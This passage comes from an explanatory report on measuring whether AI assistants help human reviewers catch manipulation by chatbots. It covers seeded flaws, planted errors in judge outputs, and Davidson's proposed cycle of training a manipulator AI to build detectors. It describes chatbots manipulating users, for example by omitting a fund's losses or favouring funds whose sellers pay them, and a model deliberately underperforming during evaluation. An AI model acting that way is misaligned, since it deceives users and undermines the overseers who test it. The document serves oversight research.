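Seeded cases with known answers show whether an assistant helps at all. Leike recommends making a flawed copy of a real reply and showing each evaluator either the original or the copy, chosen at random. Some evaluators would have an assistant and others would not. For the ten reviewers, someone could add a false deadline to an honest conversation about savings. If unaided reviewers notice 60% of such additions, and the company wants an 80% chance of detecting an improvement to 75%, it needs about 150 altered conversations in each group. It also needs unaltered ones, to check whether the assistant only makes reviewers more suspicious.

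People tend to plant flaws that are too easy to find. A member of Leike's audience also pointed out that an assistant might detect the tampering rather than the flaw. For example, it could flag a planted sentence about a deadline only because the sentence doesn't match the chatbot's usual style.

Companies can plant errors in the assistant's own reports as well. *EduPanel* (2026) did this with an AI judge that rates teaching videos. Experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct outputs. They caught 51% of the false positives but only 40% of the false negatives, which may mean it is harder to notice what an assistant has overlooked. At these rates, if an assistant were wrong in 5% of cases, fewer than one in five of the experts' objections would be justified. The experts often recognised that the AI judge was wrong but did not change their own ratings.

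As with judge models, an assistant from a different developer may share fewer blind spots with the chatbot, but this isn't guaranteed. *AI Watchdog* used a model from Meta to monitor one from OpenAI, but did not compare this with using the same model for both. The company can estimate ρ by giving both assistants the same seeded conversations and counting how many conversations both miss.

### Learning from manipulation made on purpose

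In *Let's use AI to harden human defenses against AI manipulation?* (2022), Tom Davidson proposes a more ambitious way to prepare reviewers. Developers would train one AI system, in a secure setting, to convince people of both true and false statements by any means that work. A second system would study those conversations and describe the manipulation techniques in terms people can understand. Developers would then train limited detectors to recognise each technique, and teach the techniques to human overseers. Next, the first system would try again on people helped by a detector, which would push it to find new techniques. Developers would repeat the cycle until no new techniques appeared, and start again with every generation of models.

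The system trained to manipulate would never be released, but the detectors would. Davidson hopes this would keep the detectors ahead of the chatbots people use.

He separates persuasion techniques by whether they favour the truth. A symmetric technique works about as well for false conclusions as for true ones. The remark about loving fathers is symmetric because it works as well for a terrible fund as for an excellent one. An asymmetric technique works much better for true conclusions. For example, a chatbot might invite the man to compare the fund's audited results with those of its rivals. Developers could train chatbots to prefer asymmetric techniques, and detectors could show reviewers how much more often a technique accompanies false claims than true ones.

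That information would be more useful where manipulation is more common. Suppose a technique is three times as common in manipulative conversations as in harmless ones. In a debate where either side is equally likely to be right, seeing the technique raises the probability of manipulation from 50% to 75%. In ordinary traffic where 0.076% of conversations are manipulative, it raises the probability only to about 0.23%.

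Davidson himself lists many objections. Some techniques may be too complicated for people to understand, and others may work only in a particular setting, so tests on general knowledge would never reveal them. The second objection looks stronger now than in 2022, because Zaman and colleagues found that how much a model manipulated in one environment barely predicted how much it manipulated in another. Davidson suggests testing with statements that resemble the system's real work and with the people who actually oversee it, ideally when they don't expect it. This would be slow and would take those people away from other work.

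A model might also hold back during the exercise if it had aims of its own and understood that the results would be used against it. Looking for techniques in the text cannot catch manipulation by omission; in the conversation about the fund, for example, no sentence reveals the loss that the chatbot left out. Davidson proposes comparing large numbers of replies instead, which could show, for example, that a chatbot mentions bad years less often for funds whose sellers pay it. He doubts that the method would work for systems far more intelligent than people, but thinks it could let people supervise a wider range of systems.

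None of these experiments has yet run the full cycle with human reviewers, but some have tested parts of it. In *AI Watchdog*, explaining five manipulative patterns to people beforehand did not significantly change what they did, though a short briefing is a weak version of the training Davidson has in mind. The failed detector in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* suggests that naming a technique is much easier than getting a model to recognise it reliably. However, that model had not been trained on examples from a persuader, which Davidson's method would provide.

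Example conversations that show which techniques work on people could be used to train a better manipulator as easily as a better detector. Hackenburg and colleagues published 24 example conversations from their data and withheld the rest, partly because transcripts labelled with how far each person's opinion moved could be used to train persuasive models.
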